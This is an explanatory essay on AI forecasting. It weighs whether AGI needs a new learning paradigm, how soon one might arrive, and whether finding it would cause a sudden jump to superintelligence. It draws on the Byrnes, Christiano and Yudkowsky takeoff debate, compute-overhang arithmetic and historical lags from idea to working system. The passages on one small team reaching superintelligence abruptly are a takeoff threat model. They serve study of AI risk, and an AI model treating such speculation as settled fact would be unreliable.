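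The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks. They built on a 1969 method by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so their proof replaces it with a long chain of "theta lifts", a kind of transformation that number theorists already knew.

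Reports differ on how much of this idea was Claude's. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026) says Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. On either account, the central step used known tools in a new way, as many advances in human mathematics do.

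The proof also counts against a strong version of Byrnes's claim. Its first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so Claude must have built on many of its own earlier results, which were stored in the Lean files rather than in its weights. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. But Lean also removed the danger Byrnes worries about, because it would reject a mistaken step before anything else could depend on it. Most fields have no such checker, and people developed mathematics for thousands of years without one.

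The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Ord is right about the evidence so far, but if AI had founded a new field, we might not recognise it yet. Confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century, a problem raised in Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics.

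AI research may depend less on new concepts than mathematics does. Douglas argues that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention, its main component. If he is right, recombining known ideas was enough to produce the invention behind most of the efficiency gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A system that is good at recombining ideas might find the next such invention.

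### The same models at an office job

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It reported that none met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's broad index of capabilities. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

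On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Only the reuse of old ideas suggests trouble with forming concepts. The other faults are failures of judgment, and the models' preference for their own work is an example of the poor self-assessment Greenblatt described. Epoch's employees have also had months or years of correction from colleagues. Giving a model months of similar feedback would test Patel's claim more directly.

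The results in mathematics and on office tasks are compatible, because AI can do important new work where a computer can check each step but still falls short where someone has to judge what is worth doing. To take over nearly any job, AI probably does need a better way of learning. It probably doesn't need one to transform a few sciences, which could be enough to meet Karnofsky's definition. Patel's current position depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like Epoch's office tasks, and the two rejected studies suggest that parts of AI research are not.

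### How long is the wait if a new paradigm is needed?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that needing a new paradigm doesn't make AGI distant. He estimated the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The Transformer paradigm dates from 2017, so it had lasted nine years.

One way to derive the rule is to assume that we are observing the paradigm at a random point in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The paradigm will last more than *t* years in total only if its first nine years turn out to be less than 9/*t* of its life, so

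$$P(T > t) = \frac{9}{t}$$

where *T* is its total lifetime. The median comes from setting 9/*t* to one half, which gives a total of 18 years, or nine more. For the 25th percentile, the chance of lasting longer must be three quarters. This gives a total of 12 years, or three more.

Alexander also considers the possibility that AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010. Using the 16 years since then instead of 9 gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25th percentile of about five.

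| Further wait | Chance of an advance as big as the Transformer | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

Alexander concludes that even people who think LLMs can never become AGI should put a 25% chance on the necessary paradigm arriving within three to five years. Many people who think LLMs can become AGI expect AGI in about the same time.

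The rule depends heavily on when one starts counting. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning models in 2024, and counting from those gives a median wait of only two years. The list has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985 and given only a 21% chance that it would take until 2010 or later.

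The next big paradigm also might not provide the missing ability. For example, it could make training cheaper but leave models just as bad at retaining what they learn. The chance of the necessary advance is therefore lower than the chance in the table, which covers any advance of a certain size.

The rule also doesn't account for how much effort goes into finding a new paradigm. Alexander thinks this makes his estimate too slow, because the field is gaining researchers quickly and AI will increasingly do research itself. If AI doubled the pace of all AI research, three years' worth of research would take 18 months. But METR measured how fast present models are improving, not how fast researchers are finding alternatives. And Alexander expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms as long as LLMs keep getting better.

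## If a missing ability were found, would capability jump?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that if LLMs lack something essential and somebody finds it, an obscure method would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, with so little extra work that one small team could do it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued since 2018 that important technologies seldom arrive this way. They mainly disagree about how useful an unfinished version of the method would be.

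### From an obscure method to superintelligence

Byrnes credits most of human intelligence to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that begins with random settings. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet this one design, which evolved on the African savannah, enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly compact algorithm can do all this and that nobody has found it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories have no practical use.

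He also expects this algorithm to need very little compute, and thinks it could learn from scratch to human level with a thousandth of what went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would be about 2 × 10^22. He imagines a team training it in a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. That is roughly consistent with the compute estimate, since an H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second and ten of them would need at least 23 days.

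Byrnes expects a sudden jump mostly because of how he thinks the algorithm would learn. An LLM imitates human text, so even a crude one soon writes passable prose, but it is then unclear how to improve it much beyond what people already know. Byrnes's learner would not imitate in this way, and neither do people. A person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" rather than repeating it, and children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. Byrnes compares his learner to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little.

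A learner of this kind might be worse than LLMs at everything it does for years, so it would attract little money or attention. To outdo LLMs at intellectual work, it would have to use language and reason well. Byrnes can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that would remain by then, so he estimates that reaching it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. His upper limit for the time needed is two years, in which a team of 15, about as many people as worked on AlphaGo, would do 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a single training run outdoes LLMs and reaches superintelligence in the same week. By his account, developers in the *AI 2027* scenario put in millions of person-years to make the same progress.

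This leap would not require AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Most people who expect a rapid takeoff think that AI will be hard to improve (high recalcitrance) but that automated researchers will put an enormous amount of effort and skill into improving it (high optimisation power). Byrnes thinks the right algorithm would be so easy to improve that a few people would be enough for a rapid takeoff.

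The existence of the brain doesn't establish that capability would jump. Ryan Greenblatt, replying under Byrnes's post, pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet developers still needed years of work to get this far, so a simple algorithm can take a long time to perfect. Byrnes's conclusion depends much more on his claims that training would take little compute and that early versions would be useless. Progress would have to wait for chips if training took a lot of compute, and if early versions were useful, people would notice them and capability would rise in steps.

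His two years also start later as LLMs improve. He counts from when a new method becomes impressive, meaning that it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do far more now than when he wrote. His example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite billions of dollars was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in 2026. A new method now has to get much further before it stands out, so it has less left to do to reach superintelligence. The interval may therefore be short partly because he starts counting late. Someone who tracked, say, how many examples the method needed on small problems might see years of steady progress first, as people did with aeroplanes before any could cross the Atlantic.

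### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano set out the opposing view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. If many people want to build something, a slightly worse version is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, so the world would already be changing by the time the better one arrived.

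He supports this with an argument about investment. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. Investors looking for such opportunities would therefore fund AIs of intermediate capability.

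In a debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that some precursor nearly always exists but denied that it has much effect. He argued that a design with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 10% of the impact of one with all of them. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower.

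He also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction dies out. If they lead to 1,001, it grows. Starting from a million neutrons, the difference after 10,000 generations is

$$10^6 \times 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 45 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 10^6 \times 1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22 \text{ billion}$$

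A 0.2% change in the design makes the reactor work. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, so a mediocre self-improver might appear only a month, or an hour, before a great one.

Christiano expects the mediocre stage to last long enough to matter. In the debate he described AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

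$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

In principle, the pace would double without limit within a year, though each doubling would follow from the one before. So he argues against a jump but does not rule out very fast change. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave even a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Coding assistants were an early test. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a demonstration that was still almost useless, and predicted that gradually better assistants would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. That prediction has held up well. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which also looks like the middle stage he described. But LLMs have been developed by large companies in public view, so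 this is weaker evidence about a method that hardly anyone is working on.

Christiano agrees that neglected things are easier to improve. He thought AlphaGo's rapid progress could reflect DeepMind's spending in a field where others had spent little, but that anyone trying to make similarly rapid progress on transformative AI would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research. Several of the best counterexamples come from neglected fields. Byrnes lists wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025, but concedes that such breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are extremely large.

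The algorithm he has in mind has not been neglected, since by his account people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. But most of them were trying to explain the brain rather than build a product. Christiano's argument about profits applies less to that work, because investors can't fund a slightly worse version of an algorithm nobody has identified.

### Chimpanzees and humans

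Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, brains got bigger and animals got somewhat cleverer. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had no dramatic consequences, but the second eventually led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

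The step to humans took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common, or 1.4%. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. The comparison is very forced, as noted in the blog, but it gives an idea of how abrupt a similar step in AI might be.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so it could easily have left untried some simple changes that would have made them much better at technology. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A chief executive who cared about profit wouldn't have left such an easy gain for so long, and AI companies care a great deal about how useful their products are.

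Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the delay doesn't matter much. Evolution changes animals by adding a modest number of genes, so a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to enable a huge range of new abilities. So such changes are possible, whether or not anybody is looking for them. He thought *Takeoff Speeds* relied too heavily on treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the exceptions.

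In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a forum discussion of the same example, one commenter argues that simple changes probably did exist, because humans evolved. For AI, the commenter says, the question is whether developers would overlook such changes. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to much greater individual intelligence.

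Christiano's argument is stronger for usefulness in general, since thousands of people are trying to make AI more useful. But they could overlook a way of learning that looks worse than an LLM until it is nearly finished. Scott Alexander expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms as long as LLMs keep getting better. Each company would have good reasons to keep improving a product that works, but the missing ability would remain undeveloped.

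### Eleven arguments for a jump

In early 2018 AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is more likely than other technologies to jump in capability. It found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

| Argument for a jump | Verdict | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| A small evolutionary change made humans far more successful than other apes | Weak | Evidence that evolution was selecting for the abilities that set people apart |
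| Bigger brains brought outsized gains, so more hardware might too | Weak | Evidence that brain size, not shared knowledge, explains human success |
| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Countered | A strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop |
| Intelligence comes from one simple algorithm | Weak | Evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps |
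| Developers can make many copies of one finished system | Confused | Some other large jump happening first |
| Finding a design takes far more computing than training or running it | Weak | A stronger version that the reviewers may have missed |
| The first AGI may start at a high level on some new measure | Unlikely | Past examples of valuable technologies that started high |
| AlphaZero was itself a jump | Not investigated | Evidence of a large jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve |
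| A system that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | Countered | Similar jumps when other technologies replaced each other |
| A small technical gain may cross a threshold in value | Weak | Little, since this gives no reason to single out AI |
| Overtaking people is itself a threshold | Weak | Evidence that human abilities span a very narrow range |

AI Impacts wanted quantitative evidence that the feedback loop could be fast, and METR's measurements at Anthropic provide some, so the verdict on the loop now needs revising. However, the measurements support rapid acceleration rather than a jump.

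AI Impacts illustrates a threshold in value with a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gun makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the finished gun would cost far more, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. This argument holds only if the makers know about the threshold and have some idea how to reach it. If nobody knows which learning method will prove valuable, nobody can bid up the cost of developing it in advance.

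Byrnes's case is closest to the argument from one simple algorithm. AI Impacts answered that argument by pointing out that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. This is a good reason to start with a low probability of a jump. But this section assumes that LLMs have hit a limit and that a different algorithm gets past it. The reason is weaker under that assumption, because many of the simple inventions in the comparison didn't have to get past a limit that had stopped an earlier method.

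According to AI Impacts, copying software doesn't cause a jump by itself, because a new program usually replaces one that was nearly as good. A new audio player can spread to a million computers, but those computers already had audio players. But copying can make an existing jump bigger. If somebody found human-level software long after the hardware to run it had become common, the software could spread quickly to many machines that had been doing less valuable work.

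### What would slow progress down?

Byrnes lists advantages that AI would have over people, such as speed, size and the ability to copy itself. Christiano's side replies that developers could use all of these before AI reached human level, to make up for its weaknesses. AI would then already be relying on those advantages when it reached human level, so it wouldn't rapidly surpass that level.

Byrnes responded that slow progress needs a bottleneck, so the ingredients can't all be too easy to slow it down. Something must let the new method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he couldn't see what that would be. He added that researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the outline.

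One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must have been useful before all 20 were in place. Researchers with a few of the 20 might have an AI that was extremely expensive to run or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years.

Another commenter compared copying the brain to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed steam engines through a series of cruder ones that worked, but someone copying a modern one may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. So researchers copying the brain may not get useful intermediate results, even if evolution did. The objection from evolution is strongest if people develop the new method by trial and error, as they have with most machine learning, and weakest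 if they copy it from the brain.

Greenblatt proposed computing efficiency as a different bottleneck. The first version to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap could take a while. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. That would meet Byrnes's challenge, because an inefficient learner could be impressive and still improve only as fast as its developers made it more efficient or bought more chips.

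### Three thousand lifetimes of learning

Greenblatt had worked out the other side of this in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing in a lifetime. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 3 × 10^14 operations a second. Developers would soon be doing training runs of 10^27 FLOP, which is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

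If a new algorithm learned as much as a person does from each example and used no more compute to do it, a single training run could contain 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that this would almost immediately produce AI far more capable than any person. If there is no such leap, either the algorithm learns less from each example than people do, or it uses more compute on each one.

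The number of lifetimes depends on how much compute the new algorithm needs to learn what a person learns.

| Compute needed, compared with a person | Lifetimes of learning in a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| One fifteenth (Byrnes's estimate) | 50,000 |
| The same | 3,300 |
| 100 times as much | 33 |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.33 |

In the top two rows, developers already own thousands of times the computing power they need. This surplus is the overhang, and capability could jump as soon as they used it. In the fourth row, the largest training run has enough computing power for about three lifetimes, so a new learner might start roughly as capable as a well-educated person and improve from there.

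Moving from the fourth row to the second might not take long. According to Patel, the compute in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues found that language models became about 2.8 times more efficient each year. If both rates applied to the new method, the number of lifetimes per run would grow about 11-fold a year, and going from 3.3 to 3,300 lifetimes would take just under three years. If only efficiency improved, the same 1,000-fold increase would take nearly seven years. A new method might improve faster, because nobody would have made the easy efficiency gains yet.

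The best current evidence suggests that efficient learning is expensive. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person, but at about 19 times the cost per game. Astra is an LLM and was learning within a session, so a different algorithm might cost more or less.

A learner with enough compute for 3,300 lifetimes would also need experience to learn from. It could read very quickly and practise in simulations, but it would still have to wait for laboratory results, customers' reactions and elections. So the jump would probably be largest in work that people can do entirely on a computer.

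Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the range of human ability. He measured skill in standard deviations, which reflect how widely players differ. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median, the best player in the world about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman is a gain of 5.5. Programs in the AlphaZero family gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that the full gain would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. A 3,300-fold compute overhang would supply that increase immediately.

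But he expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 for each tenfold increase when it reaches the level of top humans. If that rate held over the whole range, the same improvement would take

$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much compute. An overhang of 3,300 would then take a skilled system past the best human but not to strongly superhuman. Even a large stock of idle chips might produce a leap that ends sooner than Byrnes expects.

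If a lifetime of learning takes so little compute, it is odd that nobody has reproduced it in a machine. One commenter on Byrnes's post put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had similarly objected that estimates based on a human lifetime imply a substantial chance that developers could have trained transformative AI with less compute than DeepMind used in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Byrnes answers in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the brain uses a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, so experience with neural networks doesn't show how much compute that algorithm needs.

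That answer is consistent, but each year in which researchers can afford such experiments and don't succeed makes it more likely that the algorithm is very hard to find or needs more compute than Byrnes thinks. The same commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from the low price, that researchers can only now afford many experiments on this scale. He thought this alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

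### Combining a new method with LLMs

Developers might combine a new learning method with existing LLMs, which Greenblatt considers one of the main reasons to expect gradual progress. An early version of the method might add a little to an LLM, a better version might add more, and the gains would blend into the existing trend. Developers could also train the new learner partly by imitation. A machine with a brain-like algorithm might be able to absorb 10^26 FLOP worth of the best human writing, which no person can, and would probably be useful sooner as a result. The original AlphaGo imitated human games before it practised against itself.

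Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He imagines a brain module that makes a person automatically repeat what she has heard others say in the same situation, and he thinks it would get in the way of her understanding. He also doubts that developers could graft useful parts of the brain onto an LLM, because he thinks the cortex is the crucial part and AI researchers already know about the others. An early hybrid that was no better than an ordinary LLM wouldn't contradict him, since his two years begin only when the new method does something LLMs can't.

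Greenblatt replied that developers don't need to copy the brain exactly, only to find some way to use the data. LLMs that train on large amounts of computer code get better at other things too, so they do more than repeat what they have seen. This seems the stronger position, because a company with a promising new learner and a trillion words of text would have good reason to try combining them, and only one of many possible combinations has to work.

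Byrnes offered a rough analogy in which LLMs are like the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy suggests a different outcome from the one Byrnes forecasts. The earlier Go programs were already good, and DeepMind overtook them using a large amount of computing power. By analogy, LLMs would automate much of human work first, and a new paradigm would then pass the best people over a year or two. That would be fast, but it would take far more resources than a small project has.

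Combining methods could also make a jump bigger. LLMs already know far more than any person and work much faster. If they lack only the ability to keep learning, the first system to add it would start with their knowledge and speed instead of working its way up from a child's level.

The size of the jump, in years of the old trend, also depends on when LLMs would have reached the same ability. Suppose a new method reaches some level of ability in 2029. The jump is two years if LLMs would have reached that level in 2031, and 21 years if they would have needed until 2050. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence, so for him the jump is enormous almost by definition. People who expect LLMs to reach it soon should expect a new paradigm to cause only a small jump, even if they agree with Byrnes about the brain.

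### Patel's change of emphasis

In June 2025 Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once AI could learn on the job. Copies of one model would spread through the economy, learn different jobs and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithm. But he didn't expect a company to suddenly announce that it had solved the problem. Companies have an incentive to release new features quickly, so the public would see a broken early version first and get plenty of warning.

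By December he mainly expected gradual progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected some company to release a feature in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and he thought this would count as progress. Human-level continual learning might then take another 5 to 10 years.

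He no longer expected the first company with the new feature to gain a lasting lead. He thought rivals would try the feature, work out how it was done, and soon produce a slightly better one. People had predicted before that one company would pull ahead for good because it had more users or more synthetic data, but competition had grown fiercer.

He also expected learning from experience to have diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal on the job, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. He suspected the gains would follow a power law. If total learning grew with the number of copies raised to the power 0.3, for example, a million copies would learn only about eight times as much as a thousand.

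Patel allowed that a complete solution would decide the race if it appeared suddenly, but he thought this wouldn't happen. He is probably right about an LLM company adding a new feature, because it would need to release versions along the way to earn revenue for its chips, and its customers and competitors would see each one.

Byrnes expects different people to make the breakthrough. If training costs little, a small team has no need to sell an early version, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive while the developers are still testing. In that case the public would not have seen a broken early version and rivals would have had no product to study, although the ideas behind the system might have been published years earlier.

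## How long have published ideas taken to work?

If the ideas behind a breakthrough are published before anyone makes them work, the time from publication to a working system determines how much warning people get. Six of the best-known techniques in modern AI took between seven months and 23 years to become useful, typically about four years. Engineering took only part of that time. Often researchers lacked data or computing power, or no funder expected the idea to make money.

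### Nuclear fission and gene editing

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In a recollection that Atomic Archive quotes, he said it would need an element that emits two neutrons when it absorbs one. He patented the idea, but nobody knew which elements would do this, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science*.

Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought he had made heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium by accident in December 1938 and published their result in January 1939. *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, calls fission "a totally unanticipated phenomenon". More money might not have shortened the five-year delay, because physicists didn't know what to look for.

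The first reactor came almost four years after the 1939 publication, and the first bomb six and a half years after it. AIP's *Nuclear energy chronology* dates the reactor to 2 December 1942 and the bomb test to 16 July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, officially began on 13 August 1942, according to the National Park Service. By then, more than half of the time from publication to bomb had passed, much of it spent on small experiments and efforts to persuade governments.

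The Manhattan Project took 35 months and spent most of its money on producing uranium-235 and plutonium. About 84% went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made these materials, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, according to figures from the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Construction of the plants took about a year to reach full pace. Spending is an imperfect guide to time, and Los Alamos had to redesign the plutonium bomb in 1944. But the uranium bomb was simple enough that the United States used it without testing it first, within weeks of having enough uranium.

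CRISPR gene editing went much faster. Bacteria use CRISPR as a defence system to cut up the DNA of viruses. On 28 June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in test tubes that one of its proteins, Cas9, would cut DNA at a chosen place when given a matching piece of RNA as a guide. On 3 January 2013, teams led by Feng Zhang and George Church reported using it to edit DNA inside human cells.

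The teams spent the six months adapting the system. They rewrote the Cas9 gene so that human cells could read it efficiently, and added a tag that carries the protein into the nucleus, where the DNA is. The rest was ordinary laboratory work, because biologists already had ways to get DNA into cells and check the cuts from working with older, clumsier gene-editing tools. Zhang's group had also started on CRISPR before June 2012, so the work took longer than the gap between the two publications. Medical use took much longer still. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in November 2023, more than eleven years after the original paper.

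### The dates for six AI techniques

The table shows the time from the first full public description of each technique to the first system that clearly beat its rivals or that many people found useful. Fission and CRISPR are there for comparison.

| Technique | Published | First useful system | Lag | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | January 1939 | Reactor, December 1942 | 3 years 11 months | Winning support, then obtaining pure materials |
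| | | Bomb, July 1945 | 6 years 6 months | Producing uranium-235 and plutonium |
| CRISPR gene editing | June 2012 | Edited human cells, January 2013 | 6 months | Adapting a bacterial protein |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | Lack of data and compute |
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | DALL·E 2, an image generator, April 2022 | 7 years 1 month | Lack of interest |
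| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2 years 11 months | Deciding to pay for compute |
| | | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | The same, then making the model follow instructions |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | Waiting for a good enough language model |
| Training on checkable problems | March 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2 years 6 months | Better starting models and engineering |
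| Muon, a training procedure | December 2024 | Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, July 2025 | 7 months | Engineering |

The median for the six AI techniques is 3 years 9 months if the Transformer's lag ends with GPT-3, and 5 years if it ends with ChatGPT. Other choices of endpoint would change individual lags much more. The Transformer had no lag for translation, because it beat the best existing systems in tests reported in the paper that introduced it. Convolutional networks could read handwritten digits in 1989, and banks were using them on cheques in the 1990s, long before they worked well on ordinary photographs.

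### Waiting for data and compute

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image, so it can recognise the same shape anywhere in it. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined the two to read handwritten postcodes. Their network had fewer than 10,000 separate weights and was trained on about 7,300 images.

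AlexNet used the same basic idea with 60 million weights and 1.2 million photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Such cards had been practical for general computing only since 2007, and the ImageNet photo collection came out in 2009. Even a team that believed in the method would have struggled to get AlexNet's result much before 2010, so a lack of data and compute accounts for about 20 of the 23 years.

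Doubt probably lengthened that wait. The web held millions of photographs years before 2009, and somebody more confident that a network could use them might have labelled them sooner. *Citations Are Late* (2026), a study of 35,265 computer-vision papers, found that the share relying on deep convolutional networks rose from 0% in 2010 to about 79% in 2019, while the share relying on hand-designed image features fell from 45% to 1%. Signs that researchers were disputing the need for hand-designed features passed the study's threshold in early 2013, within months of AlexNet, which changed more minds than two decades of papers had.

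Sometimes it is easy to get the missing data but hard to notice that they are missing. Computers made a breakthrough in recognising faces around 2000 with fairly little processing power. In SciLogs' *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the vision researcher Alexei Efros credits it to people realising that programs also need pictures without faces. Three different algorithms did about equally well once they had such pictures.

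### Eighteen years for algorithms, three for datasets

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, that a lack of data delays most breakthroughs in AI. He listed six well-publicised advances and calculated how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each advance.

| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
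|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

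The arithmetic is right, but several of the cases are doubtful. Wissner-Gross describes the 1994 system as reaching human level on spontaneous speech, although its data came largely from people reading newspaper articles aloud. Microsoft researchers did not announce human parity on ordinary conversation until late 2016. Deep Blue depended heavily on special chips that searched around 200 million positions a second. The Atari "dataset" was a set of playable games, which can produce as much data as a developer has the computing power to collect.

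He also measured the ages of algorithms and datasets differently. For five of the six advances, he dated the algorithm from an early ancestor, of which the winning system used only "a variant", but he dated several datasets from their latest version. Watson's copy of Wikipedia was a year old, while Wikipedia had existed for ten years. This test makes anything that people renew every year or two look like the bottleneck. That would include computer hardware as well as data, so the tally can't show which of them was the bottleneck.

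The 18-year average also depends on when he was writing. Subtracting each algorithm's age from the date of its breakthrough shows that all six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992. That decade was productive, and systems kept using its algorithms for the next twenty years, so the lags in his list grow longer as the breakthroughs get later. His list also starts from famous successes, so it leaves out large datasets that produced no breakthrough. Testing his theory would require starting from the datasets and counting how many produced a breakthrough within three years.

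A prediction by Wissner-Gross provides a better test. He suggested that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to pass standard exams and write long creative works within a few years. Language models later did both, but they learned mostly from text that was already on the web, and they used vastly more compute and the Transformer, which Google published in 2017. For language, at least, most of the data was available before the algorithm and the hardware.

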